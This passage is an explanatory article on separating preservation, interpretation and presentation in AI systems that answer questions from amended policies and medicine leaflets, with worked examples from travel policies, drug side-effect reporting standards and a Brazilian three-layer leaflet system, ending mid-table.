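# Separating preservation, interpretation and presentation in AI systems that summarise regulatory and policy documents

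## The three jobs of an assistant that answers questions about rules

An assistant that answers questions about rules is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary words and replies from a collection of official documents, such as a company's policies, a country's statutes, or the leaflets that come with medicines. Today it is usually built on a large language model. Its three jobs are to preserve the documents, interpret them, and word an answer for the person who asked. Many systems combine these jobs, which can make it hard to tell which one failed when an answer is wrong.

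Suppose a company has a travel policy. Since January 2024, clause 4 has read, "Employees must submit travel claims within 30 days of their return." Under clause 9, an employee who is on sick leave when that period ends may claim within 10 days of coming back to work. On 1 July 2026, the human resources department issues a second version. Clause 4 now allows 60 days, and a new clause 12 limits the change to journeys that end on or after 1 July 2026. Everything else stays the same. On 3 August, an employee asks the assistant, "I got back from Lyon on 10 June. Can I still claim my train fare?"

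The correct answer is no, because the journey ended before July, so the old limit applies, and that limit ran out on 10 July. Only an employee who was on sick leave that day might still have a claim. Reaching this answer requires clause 4 from the first version, clause 12 from the second, and clause 9. An assistant that relies only on the current clause 4 will cite a genuine clause but wrongly answer "yes, until 9 August".

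### What an ordinary retrieval system does with the question

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by search. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes RAG as two coupled parts, a retriever that finds relevant documents and a generator that drafts the reply and often adds citations. Before any search, software cuts every document into chunks. The baseline system in *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) used chunks of 512 tokens, a few hundred words each. A second program turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The question gets an embedding too, and the retriever fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

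Splitting the document into chunks can already lose the exception. Clause 9 may land in a different chunk from clause 4, and the retriever may never fetch it because it concerns sick leave while the question concerns a train fare. If the chunks carry no title and date, nothing shows which document or version "within 30 days of their return" comes from.

Versions get mixed up in the next step, the search. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses almost the same case. When an amendment turns "30 days" into "60 days", both versions are about equally similar to the question, and a retriever with no information about time cannot tell them apart. A retriever can even do worse than chance. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked a plain retriever about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, which acquired that setting only in version 2.1. The retriever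 ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven. The pages for later versions all describe the setting, so they look more relevant than the 2.0 page, where the setting's absence is the answer.

Last, the generator rewrites the text. It may merge two clauses into one sentence with one citation, soften "must" to "should", or drop a condition for brevity.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested several systems on the version problem with 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five amended UK Acts. Plain RAG answered 21% to 26% correctly, depending on the language model. A system that recorded the order of the versions, and what changed between them, answered 68% to 75% correctly. An automated process wrote the questions, no lawyer reviewed them, and most of the question types need version awareness by design, so plain RAG would probably fail less often in everyday use. The gap is still very large, but most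 of it seems easy to close. On software documentation, with one of the models, a plain system scored 40.5%, while one that only tagged each chunk with its document and version, and searched within the version the question called for, scored 85.5%.

Some questions, such as "What changed on 1 July?", need more than a tag. Neither version of clause 4 answers this one, since the first contains only the 30 and the second only the 60. Stuhlmann and colleagues had their system compare consecutive versions in advance and store the differences as separate facts. On software questions of this kind, it scored 73% to 86%, against 37% to 59% without the stored differences. However, their system does not match dates to versions, and the employee from Lyon gave a date. A person or a program still has to read clause 12 to learn that 10 June corresponds to version 1.

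### Preservation, interpretation and presentation

*PRISMA* (Neves, Correa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-layer system for Brazilian medicine leaflets. It argues that most AI in pharmacy combines three different operations in a single technical layer. It says this causes problems including the loss of provenance, which is the record of where a statement came from, what process produced it, and who or what carried out that process. The distinction also applies outside pharmacy. The preservation layer stores source documents unchanged and keeps every version. The interpretation layer turns passages into statements of what the document says, and this can be done by machines, people or both. The presentation layer selects and words those statements for a particular reader. A view is what this layer shows to one role, such as a line manager or a payroll clerk.

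Each job can fail while the other two work. If the company had overwritten the first version on 1 July, the assistant could not have recovered the 30-day limit, however well it read. Electronic documents have long had this problem. *Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001), a set of lecture slides, shows two states of the same page from a US government report on genome databases. One has "fully atomized" where the other has "fully relationalized", and the page had no edition number or footnote to mark the change.

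Even when both versions are safely stored, a reader can overlook clause 12, or count the 30 days from the return to the office instead of the return home. A faithful reading can also mislead the employee if the answer leaves out something that matters. "The deadline was 10 July" is true, but it would wrongly deter somebody who spent that week in hospital. Each kind of error needs a different repair. The company can restore a file, correct a reading once for everyone who relies on it, or change what one view includes. If a system does everything in one pass, the company can't choose where to intervene.

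Neves and colleagues support the split by citing the information scientist Michael Buckland, who distinguished information as a thing (the document) from the process of becoming informed and from the knowledge that results. The jobs are harder to separate in practice. Choosing the version that governs the Lyon journey depends on the meaning of clause 12, so it belongs to interpretation, though it looks like a job for the archive. Preservation can guarantee that both versions are there, with their dates. Legislation is stored in point-in-time versions, which give the text of each provision as it stood on a given date, for the same reason.

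### What an archive can guarantee

Archivists have a standard for the first job, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which came out of the space agencies' need to keep mission data usable for decades. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025) dates the current third edition, ISO 14721:2025, to March 2025. It replaces the 2012 edition and, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, is identical to a document that the space agencies' standards committee issued in December 2024.

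In OAIS, information moves through three packages. The producer sends the archive a submission package. In this case, the human resources department sends the new policy file with a note of who approved it and when it takes effect. The archive uses this to build the archival package, which it preserves. According to a library guide from UPRM, the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, the archival package includes provenance, technical details and "fixity information" as well as the files themselves. The user receives a dissemination package on request. For the Lyon question, it should contain both versions of the policy.

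Fixity means that nobody has altered the file. The usual evidence for it is a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. As York University Libraries' *Glossary of terms* explains, the archive later computes the code again and compares it with the stored one. A match shows that the file is the same as before, but not that it was right to begin with. If the department submitted an unapproved draft, that draft will pass the check as long as nobody alters it.

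The ISO model does "not specify a design or an implementation", so two conforming archives may look quite different. They share a set of duties, including keeping the information understandable to a defined group of users. Those duties don't include deciding whether a particular employee may claim a particular train fare. A dissemination package delivers the policy, which still has to be interpreted.

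### Writing down where an answer came from

For the path from document to answer there is a second standard, PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds provenance from three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a clause. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and running software can be one. A correct answer to the Lyon question would leave a record like this, in slightly simplified notation:

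| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| wasDerivedFrom(policy-v2, policy-v1), type: revision | Version 2 is a revised form of version 1 |
| wasAttributedTo(policy-v2, HR-department) | The department is responsible for version 2 |
| used(answering, question) | The answering process took in the question, with its date of 10 June |
| used(answering, clause-4-v1) | It took in the old time limit |
| used(answering, clause-12-v2) | It took in the clause that limits the change to later journeys |
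| used(answering, clause-9-v1) | It took in the sick-leave exception |
| wasGeneratedBy(answer, answering) | The process produced the answer on 3 August |
| wasAssociatedWith(answering, assistant) | The assistant, a software agent, carried out the process |
| actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, HR-department) | The department delegated the task and keeps some responsibility for the result |

The last line matters if the answer is wrong, because it keeps a human institution in the record alongside the software. But the table lacks the line many people would want most, recording that the answer was derived from clause 4. W3C treats use as necessary for derivation but not as proof of it. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not then derive from that paint. Similarly, a RAG system can accurately log which chunks it passed to the model, but the log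 will not show which of them shaped the reply.

In earlier work on a related problem in databases, Buneman and colleagues separated two questions about any item in a query result, where it came from and why it is there. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the distinction with a travel portal that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one result is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The where-provenance of the phone number is the single cell from which the query copied it. The why-provenance is a set of records sufficient to put HarborCruz in the result, here the agency's own row and the row for its boat trip to Monterey. The query copied nothing from the boat-trip row, but HarborCruz would not be in the result without it.

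In the reply "No, the limit was 30 days and ended on 10 July", the where-provenance of "30 days" is clause 4 of version 1, which supplied the number. The why-provenance also includes clause 12 and the date of return, which help justify the answer but did not supply the number. An anchor, meaning a reference from a statement to the exact passage and version that support it, could accurately point to the old clause 4. But a reader who followed it would find a superseded clause and might reasonably conclude that the assistant had made a mistake. Anchors for answers about amended rules therefore need to cover why-provenance as well as where-provenance.

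Where-provenance has its own weakness. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same result can copy a name from different tables. Suppose the human resources department also keeps an FAQ page that repeats the 30-day limit. Two runs of the assistant could then give the same sentence, linked to the policy in one run and to the FAQ page in the other, even though only the policy is binding.

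A database can compute both kinds of provenance because the query spells out each step. A language model has no such query, and it can also draw on what it learned in training, which a log of retrieved chunks does not record. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused*. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six small open models, this happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. In the four larger ones, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation. An automatic checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these cases.

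Answering from memory may be harmless while the cited passage agrees, but it stops being harmless when the passage is amended. The experiment shows this by replacing a value in the source, as an amendment would. The percentages are in effect the rate at which models kept giving the old value after the text had changed, and they depend on the size of the change. When dates moved by only two to five years, the two models tested at that distance gave the old value 4.6% and 8.5% of the time. A private travel policy is unlikely to be in any model's memory, but statutes and medicine leaflets are more likely to be, because they are public and widely copied.

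### Four properties of a cited answer

Suppose the assistant wrongly answers the Lyon question with "Yes, you can claim until 9 August (travel policy, clause 4)." The policy file's checksum matches, so the file is unaltered, and the policy does have a clause 4. The current clause gives 60 days, and 60 days from 10 June end on 9 August, so the cited passage supports the statement even though the statement is the wrong answer to the question asked.

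Measurements give little reason to treat one of these four properties as evidence of the next, though people often do. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten search-connected models, including OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5, and compared each citing sentence with the page it cited. All the pages were real, but 30.6% of the citations distorted their source or had no basis in it, and 27.1% came from a kind of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The two faults were barely related. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while the rates for a Claude Haiku model were 30.1% and 12.3%. These models searched the open web. For an assistant confined to company policies, the nearest equivalent to an unsuitable source is a superseded clause,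 or a current one applied to an old journey.

Whether a statement counts as supported also depends on which text the checker compares it with. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one case, an agent invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands, and cited the real documentation, which contains no such commands. A second agent then turned the invention into a cautious general claim, which passes a check against the first agent's notes but fails one against the documentation. An anchor therefore has to lead to the preserved document itself, not to an intermediate summary.

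The fourth property can also hold where the third fails. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct while its citations do not support it. Inspecting the cited passage therefore does not settle whether the answer is right, whether or not the passage supports it. For the Lyon journey, settling that requires searching for clauses the reply never mentioned and asking the employee where they were on 10 July.

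## Drug side-effect reports: the reporter's words, the coded term and the assessor's opinion

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and understanding harm from medicines. Its specialists separated a source's words from their own interpretation before language models existed. The thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s exposed how badly countries collected and shared safety information. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme to exchange individual reports across borders, as *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) recounts. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which published it, is a Geneva body that writes guidance for this field.

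The basic record is the individual case safety report, an account of what happened to one patient who took a medicine. The reporter may be a doctor, a pharmacist, the patient or a lawyer. The sender, usually a drug company or a regulator, turns the account into an electronic message. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens around the time somebody uses a medicine, whatever the cause. It counts as an adverse drug reaction only if there is at least a reasonable suspicion that the medicine caused it. Classifying an event as a reaction therefore takes a judgement, and the electronic message has a separate place for it.

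### Where the form keeps each kind of statement

The form follows E2B(R3), a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical requirements. The field descriptions here come from *E2B(R3) Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs) Implementation Guide* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of the ICH text. ICH released an updated package in January 2026 to match its revised guideline on reporting after approval, according to RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026).

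| Content | Field | Whose statement it is | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's words, in the original language and in English | E.i.1 | Reporter | No (250 characters each) |
| The coded medical term | E.i.2.1 | Sender | Yes |
| The narrative of the case | H.1 | Sender, including phrases from the reporter | Yes (up to 100,000 characters) |
| Comments on diagnosis or cause | H.2 | Reporter | No |
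| A diagnosis that draws the symptoms together | H.3 | Sender | No |
| Comments, including disagreement with the reporter | H.4 | Sender | No |
| Judgements on whether the drug caused the event | G.k.9.i.2 | Whoever made each judgement | No |

The coded term comes from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Patients describe fainting in many ways, and a database can count these reports together only if someone translates each description into a standard term. The sender picks the lowest-level MedDRA term closest to what the reporter said and records the dictionary version.

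The form requires the code but leaves the reporter's words optional. The narrative partly makes up for this, since it should include words or short phrases from the reporter, but the sender writes the narrative and chooses the phrases. Fuller originals, such as hospital records or heart traces, may stay in the sender's files. The sender should list the documents it holds and may attach them. Attachments must be embedded in the message, because FDA does not accept a link to a copy stored elsewhere. Unlike a linked copy, an embedded one can't disappear or change later without anybody noticing.

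The form documents judgements on cause more fully than coded terms. Each judgement has separate entries for its source, method and result. In an example in the guide, the reporter's overall impression of a patient's second adverse event is "not related", the company's algorithm gives "possibly related", and the company's Bayesian calculation gives 0.48. The message carries all three judgements, so nobody has to merge them into one verdict. For the coded term, the form records the dictionary version but has no field for who chose the term, or whether a person or a program did.

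### One report, two coders

In an invented case, a woman phones a drug company and says, "I started your allergy tablets on Monday, and on Wednesday my heart was racing and I blacked out." She stopped taking them and felt well the next day. The report form needs a separate block for each event, so the company enters "my heart was racing" in one and "I blacked out" in another.

The first coder chooses "palpitations", an uncomfortable awareness of one's own heartbeat, and "loss of consciousness". The second chooses "tachycardia", an abnormally fast heart rate, and "syncope", a brief faint caused by too little blood reaching the brain. Both choices are understandable, but the second coder has assumed a heart rate nobody measured and a cause nobody established. Both coders may also be wrong about the second event, because some people say "blacked out" when they mean a gap in memory, for which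 the right term would be "amnesia".

The choice of term affects what later users find. A search for the exact term "syncope" will return the second coder's version but not the first's. A regulator's reviewer who sees only "tachycardia" and "syncope" may picture a patient with a documented heart problem, when both terms come only from one sentence said over the telephone.

If the message still includes that sentence, the reviewer can see how far the second coder went beyond it. The sentence doesn't establish what happened on Wednesday, so the reviewer can ask whether she fell, whether anybody saw it and whether anybody took her pulse. Until somebody answers, the first coder's terms fit the evidence better.

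Suppose the company's doctor suspects a heart rhythm disturbance. The doctor can enter this as the sender's diagnosis and give reasons in the comments, while the codes for the woman's own complaints stay unchanged. The woman never said that the tablets caused her symptoms, but under the guide a spontaneous report implies that suspicion, and the fields for cause stay blank unless local rules require otherwise. The doctor may still add an assessment, perhaps "possibly related", because the symptoms began two days after the first tablet and ended when she stopped taking them. Someone else might point out that she had slept badly and drunk a lot of coffee. She hasn't taken the tablets again, so nobody knows whether the symptoms would return, and the form has a code for that too.

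### Correcting a report without erasing it

Reports often change after the first message. Every version must carry a different creation date, accurate to the second, which serves as its version number. The worldwide case number stays the same, so a reader can link the versions.

A second date, that of the most recent information, helps show why a version changed. Suppose the woman sends in a hospital trace showing 170 beats a minute. The company changes "palpitations" to "tachycardia" and moves the date forward because the reporter has given it new information. Suppose instead that the company first sent the second coder's version, and a colleague then reread the woman's words and replaced "syncope" with "loss of consciousness". The company marks the new message as an amendment and gives a reason, but doesn't change the information date. Comparing the versions therefore shows whether the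 facts changed or only their interpretation. An assistant that answers questions about rules needs to make the same distinction, since an answer can change because the rule changed or because somebody noticed a clause they had missed.

If the whole case proves to be a mistake, the sender nullifies it, again giving a reason. This marks the case as void, and a sender who later needs to resubmit it must use new case numbers. The standard describes what the sender transmits, so the history is preserved only if the receiving database keeps earlier messages instead of overwriting them with each new version.

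### What each group may see in EudraVigilance

EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects, gives users different views of its data depending on their role. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs it under Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, which gives full access to national medicines regulators, EMA and the European Commission. Companies get the access they need for their own safety-monitoring duties, and health professionals and the public get "appropriate" access, with personal data protected. EMA's access policy sets out which data each group can see. Members of the public can look up a medicine online, see how many reports mention a given reaction and view some details of individual cases, but they can't read the narratives. Academic researchers can apply for a larger set of data for a particular study.

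Most of these differences arise from what each group needs to do with the data and how easily the data could identify a patient. A narrative that gives a patient's age, rare illness and date of hospital admission may identify them even without a name.

Protecting the patient's privacy makes the coding harder to check. If the woman's case reached the public site with the second coder's terms, a reader would see "syncope" and could not find out that she said "I blacked out". Only someone with fuller access could compare the two. The public site could at least indicate that her words have been withheld. E2B(R3) already does this for names, with one marker for a name the sender doesn't know and another for a name the sender knows but may not pass on.

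### What AI does with these reports

Some organisations have routinely used AI since at least the 2010s to find duplicate side-effect reports, where several people have reported the same event. CIOMS lists duplicate detection in the FDA's database and in VigiBase, the WHO's global database, automatic coding of medicine names in VigiBase, and automatic sorting of incoming reports at the Swedish medicines regulator. When CIOMS published in December 2025, organisations were still experimenting with generative models to summarise narratives and draft follow-up letters to reporters. Actual use may be wider, since companies may rely largely on vendors' software that nobody has described publicly.

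Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of large language models in drug safety, published between January 2022 and March 2026. The models were better at finding drugs and events in a text than at deciding whether one had caused the other. In one study, GPT-4 identified adverse reactions with an F1 score of 0.921, using prompts designed to correct its errors. F1 combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it found, and a perfect score is 1. In another study, RAG raised a model's accuracy at retrieving data from 8.3% to 78.3%. Models checking for interactions between drugs often reported ones that the reference source did not contain, so a person has to rule out the false alarms. Most of the studies used past data or benchmarks, so they provide little evidence of how the tools would perform in a working safety department.

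A pilot study by FDA researchers used text closer to the working material. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 800 FDA reports in which people had marked the safety-relevant phrases. The researchers trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. They gave Llama-4, a much larger general model, instructions but no training on the task. BioBERT's F1 was 0.54 and Llama-4's was 0.42. On a separate set of vaccine reports, the scores were 0.53 and 0.31. These scores are much lower than 0.921 partly because a model had to get the boundaries of each phrase right.

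The ranking is weak evidence about today's best models, which are far stronger than Llama-4, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration. A more informative finding is that Llama-4 sometimes invented the numbers that mark where a phrase starts and ends. An anchor built from those numbers would point to the wrong words even if the model had named the right symptom. Ordinary software can catch many of these errors by checking whether the text at the stated position matches the phrase.

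For MedDRA coding, Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 system called ALIGN, which proposes candidate terms, evaluates them itself and reaches 87% to 90% accuracy. Its developers built it for historical clinical-trial data, where the wording is probably more clinical than a patient's on the telephone. Some of the remaining 10% to 13% may be cases like the invented example, in which two coders could each defend a different term. A reviewer with the original words can often tell those cases from plain mistakes, which is impossible from the accuracy figure alone.

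Judging cause is harder to automate, partly because experts disagree about the answers. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human assessors all agreed on a yes-or-no classification of causality in only about 61% of cases. In their own preliminary test on one well-documented series of cases, a language model tended to accept ambiguous reports that human reviewers had decided were not good enough for a judgement. Given this disagreement, it would be a mistake to store a model's verdict as a fact about the case. The E2B(R3) fields already allow a company to enter the verdict as one more assessment, with "language model" as the method, beside the opinions of the reporter and the company's own doctor.

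### What CIOMS and regulators ask for

The CIOMS group first met in May 2022, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page, and generative AI spread widely while it was still at work. The group set out general principles because it expected detailed technical rules to become outdated quickly. The amount of human supervision should depend on how much harm an undetected error could do. For some tasks a person should take part in every decision, while for others a person can monitor the system as it runs by itself and check samples of its output. An organisation that wants no human involvement in a process has to justify this with a risk assessment. CIOMS also wants organisations to disclose when and how they use AI, test it under realistic conditions, and keep enough documentation to reproduce what earlier versions of a system did.

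The form has no field for recording who or what chose the coded term. A company that wanted to tell a regulator that a program had chosen "syncope" would have to say so in its comments. If it recorded this only in an internal log, the regulator wouldn't see it.

CIOMS also warns that people tend to trust automated output too readily and are more likely to miss errors that are very rare. The mistakes of a coding system that is right 99% of the time may therefore be harder to catch than those of a less accurate one. Reviewers also can't simply rely on techniques for explaining an AI model's output, which CIOMS says give plausible hypotheses about how the output arose but no guarantee that the model worked that way. They can, however, check the coded term against the reporter's words, which don't depend on the model. Comparing "I blacked out" with "syncope" takes a few seconds and requires no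 knowledge of how the program reached its answer.

CIOMS has no power to enforce any of this. One legally binding measure it cites is the EU's AI Act, which it says requires organisations to ensure that staff who use AI systems understand them well enough. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, and in 2026 it published principles of good practice jointly with EMA. Wu and colleagues would let software do the routine, well-defined steps and leave final decisions to people, a position they consider consistent with those principles.

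### A report describes an event, but a rule sets the deadline

The woman's words are evidence about something that happened on a Wednesday. She may be mistaken, and if a witness or a hospital trace provides better evidence, the company should follow that instead.

A rule differs from a side-effect report because it creates what it states. The 30-day limit in clause 4 of the travel policy exists only because of that clause, so an investigator has nothing outside the text to measure again. If the drafter later said that she had meant 45 days, this might help somebody interpret an unclear passage, but the limit would stay at 30 days until the company adopted a new text. A telephone call about allergy tablets has no equivalent of adoption, the official act that gives a text its force.

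All versions of a case report describe the same event, so the latest is normally the best account, and the earlier ones matter mainly to somebody checking how the account developed. A new version of a rule, by contrast, usually leaves the old one correct for its own period. A safety reviewer can therefore reasonably prefer the latest version, but the answer to the Lyon question depended on a superseded clause.

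Mistakes also spread differently. One wrong code among thousands of reports changes a count slightly, and investigators should look at other evidence before they conclude that a drug is dangerous. If an assistant misreads clause 4, it may repeat the error to every employee who asks, and there is no hospital trace to check it against, so only rereading the text will expose the error. A form for recording how people or programs read rules would therefore have to require the exact words, which E2B(R3) leaves optional.

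## PATOS, Lector and PRISMA: a three-layer system for medicine leaflets

The Brazilian proposal by Neves and colleagues includes a form, called an Evidence Pack, for recording how people and programs read official texts. Each pack contains one question and its answer, the anchors that support the answer, its known limits, and a curator's decision. The curator is the qualified person who accepts, rejects or sends back a machine-assisted reading. The pack must identify the section of the document that supports the answer, but it has no field for the exact words.

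The system covers medicine leaflets and other drug documents, such as hospital monographs, clinical protocols and regulations. It does not handle side-effect reports, though Neves and colleagues say a pharmacovigilance view may need to be added later. PATOS preserves the documents, Lector helps people interpret them, and PRISMA presents the results. According to the designers, PATOS is in operation, Lector is partly complete, and PRISMA is a detailed prototype whose screens are not yet fully connected to their data.

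Their worked example is dipyrone, also called metamizole, a medicine for pain and fever. Brazilians can buy it without a prescription and take more than 215 million doses a year. The United States, the United Kingdom and France ban it because of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Neves and colleagues defend Brazil's position partly with a study of 384,668 Brazilian patients that found no cases. They also cite a rate of 0.38 cases per million inhabitants a year. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one case in a group that size over three years, so finding none is weak evidence.

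A system for reading leaflets doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it must record which regulator's approval a statement relies on, because "dipyrone is indicated for fever" is correct under Brazilian rules and incorrect under British ones.

### PATOS: keeping every version of the leaflet

PATOS stands for Preservation and Traceability of Official Sources. In the RAW stage, it keeps a bit-for-bit copy of the original file. In the CLEANED stage, software standardises the format and character encoding without changing the content. In the STRUCTURED stage, it identifies the sections and adds details such as the document's type and date. In the CURATED stage, people supervise the addition of further information and links to standard names for substances and products. PATOS also stores a checksum and a history of the processing. If the cleaning software drops a line from a dosing table, somebody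 can find the loss by checking the raw file.

PATOS keeps old versions of a leaflet when it adds new ones. For Novalgina, a well-known dipyrone brand, it holds five versions dated from February 2024 to January 2026, each with one leaflet for patients and one for health professionals. A flag marks the newest version as current. PATOS captured that version on 28 January 2026, twelve days after the date on it. The flag therefore shows only that the version is the newest one PATOS has, and it would stay in place if ANVISA, the Brazilian medicines regulator, had approved another text that PATOS had not yet fetched.

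An archive needs the full wording of each version because the manufacturer's own list of amendments may leave it out. Opella Healthcare's *NOVALGINA*, the patient leaflet that ANVISA approved in January 2025, ends with a list of amendments going back to 2013. An entry for July 2022 names the sections that changed, including the one on when not to take the medicine, but gives neither the old wording nor the new. A pharmacist who wanted to know what changed would need both texts, and the five versions in PATOS start too late to help.

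PATOS has 192 documents about dipyrone. Only 12 are leaflets from ANVISA, another 12 are monographs from two hospitals, and the remaining 168 come from public databases of drug information. So 15 in 16 are not the regulator's text, despite the "Official Sources" in the name. They can still be useful, but ANVISA approved only the leaflets, which matters when a database entry disagrees with one. Several databases may also have copied the same leaflet, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

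### Lector: from a section to an Evidence Pack

Lector starts from a DocumentRef, a record of the stored file's identifier, version, source and checksum. A language model then builds a PageIndex, a tree of the document's sections with a short summary of each. The current model is Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, but the design would work with a stronger one. Lector uses the tree to find the relevant section and draft an Evidence Pack. Finally, a curator accepts the pack, rejects it or asks for a revision, and records the decision and the reason in a CuratorialDecision.

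The model may learn only from readings that people have already approved. This prevents it from using its own unchecked drafts as a reference, but an error that a curator approves can still become training material. The rule also doesn't fully cover the PageIndex. Neves and colleagues mention supervision of the PageIndex step but no recorded approval of each summary. If a summary omits an exception, the curator may never open the section that contains it.

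Every pack has a type, because the sentences in a leaflet serve different purposes. The philosopher John Searle distinguished assertives, which commit the speaker to the truth of something, from directives, which a speaker uses to try to get someone to act. Neves and colleagues apply this distinction to medicines. The examples below come from the 2025 patient leaflet.

| Type | What the statement does | Example |
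|---|---|---|
| Indication | States a fact | The medicine is for pain and fever |
| Contraindication | Tells the reader to avoid something | Do not give it to babies under 3 months or under 5 kg |
| Dosing | Gives an instruction with a factual basis | From age 15, take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day |
| Interaction | States a fact and warns about it | It can lower the level of ciclosporin in the blood |
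| Adverse reaction | Reports an effect | Blood pressure may drop for a short time |
| Warning | Urges caution | Stop and get medical help if you develop a fever, sore throat or mouth sores |
| Precaution | Recommends monitoring or adjusted use | Avoid high doses if the kidneys or liver are failing |
| Special population | Qualifies the advice for one group | Older people's kidneys and liver may work less well |
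| Normative silence | Makes no commitment | The text contains no statement on the question |

The formal specification has these nine types, although there are seven in the summary of the working system. Including silence is one of the better ideas in the proposal, since a missing statement is neither permission nor prohibition. Neves and colleagues illustrate it with a pack on G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder.

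Choosing a pack's type can be difficult. The 2025 leaflet lists pregnancy among the reasons not to take Novalgina, then tells pregnant women not to take it without medical advice. A later section advises against it in the first three months, allows it in the second trimester if a doctor has weighed the risks and benefits, and rules it out in the last three months. A single contraindication pack would turn this guidance into a flat prohibition. Lector can split the guidance into several packs with different types and conditions, but someone has to notice every relevant passage first.

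### The indication pack, checked against the leaflets

An Evidence Pack has five parts, written EP = ⟨Q, R, P, L, C⟩. Neves and colleagues print one, EP-001, for Novalgina 500 mg tablets.

| Part | What it must contain | What EP-001 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Q, the question | The question and its type | "What is this medication indicated for?" (indication) |
| R, the response | An answer, the conditions under which it holds, and those under which it does not | Painkiller and fever reducer for adults; holds for "mild to moderate pain"; does not hold with hypersensitivity to dipyrone |
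| P, the provenance | At least one record of a document, its version, its checksum and the relevant sections | The professional leaflet of 16 January 2026, section 1.1 |
| L, the limits | Disagreements between sources, gaps, dependence on clinical circumstances, and silences | Off-label uses not covered; consult a health professional |
| C, the curation | The status, the curator and the reasons | Accepted, with placeholders for the curator and date |

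An accepted pack must include the curator's reasons, but EP-001 has none. It also has no entry for disagreements or silences. This matters because the specification uses an empty list to show that someone looked and found none, which a missing list doesn't show. Neves and colleagues may have shortened the pack for print.

A more serious problem is that the answer limits the medicine's use by how severe the pain is. Opella Healthcare's patient leaflet lists the uses as pain and fever, with no such limit. Two leaflets for professionals also have no limit in their indications: Sanofi-Aventis' *NOVALGINA* (an older text for the effervescent tablets) and Opella Healthcare's *ANADOR* (for the company's other brand of dipyrone tablets). The limit may have first appeared in the January 2026 version, which EP-001 cites. If it didn't, the model or the curator added it.

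If the limit is an addition, a doctor treating severe pain could wrongly conclude that ANVISA has not approved dipyrone for it. The word "adults" is also too narrow, because the 2025 leaflet allows the tablets from age 15. The pack gives only one contraindication, while the leaflet has nine bullet points of them, including previous agranulocytosis and impaired bone marrow. A separate contraindication pack may cover the rest, but then a prescriber needs to see both packs.

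The anchor is doubtful too. EP-001 cites the professional leaflet, but the section title it gives, "What is this medication indicated for?", comes from the patient leaflet. The two professional leaflets use "Indications", and Opella's list of amendments uses the same short style for other sections of the professional Novalgina text. The language model may have reworded the title, or Lector may have read the patient file and recorded the professional one. The only checksum Neves and colleagues print belongs to the patient file.

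This mix-up would make little difference for the indication, but it could matter more for agranulocytosis. The patient leaflet lists the symptoms that should make people stop the medicine and get help. The older professional leaflet also gives a blood count below which a doctor must stop treatment, and a pack that Lector built from the patient file would lack that number.

A required field for the exact words would have made these problems easier to catch. The curator would have seen the leaflet's one-line indication next to "mild to moderate pain", and a text search could have confirmed which file contained the quoted line.

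### PRISMA: what each role sees

PRISMA is supposed to give each reader only what their task requires. Neves and colleagues cite a review of software for prescribing to children, where staff overrode 63% to 95% of alerts. They suggest that people may ignore alerts partly because every role gets the same yes-or-no message.

PRISMA chooses what to show using context graphs, which record the conditions under which a statement holds. The graph for "dipyrone is indicated for pain and fever" records the authority behind the statement, the area of practice, the patients and the clinical circumstances. PRISMA then produces four views.

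| View | Main reader | What it is meant to provide | What the dipyrone example shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Regulatory pharmacist | Registration, legal status, version history | Registration number, authorisation status, storage conditions, barcode |
| Prescription | Doctor | Indications, strengths, restrictions, evidence | Strength, form, classification code, daily-dose figure, available packs |
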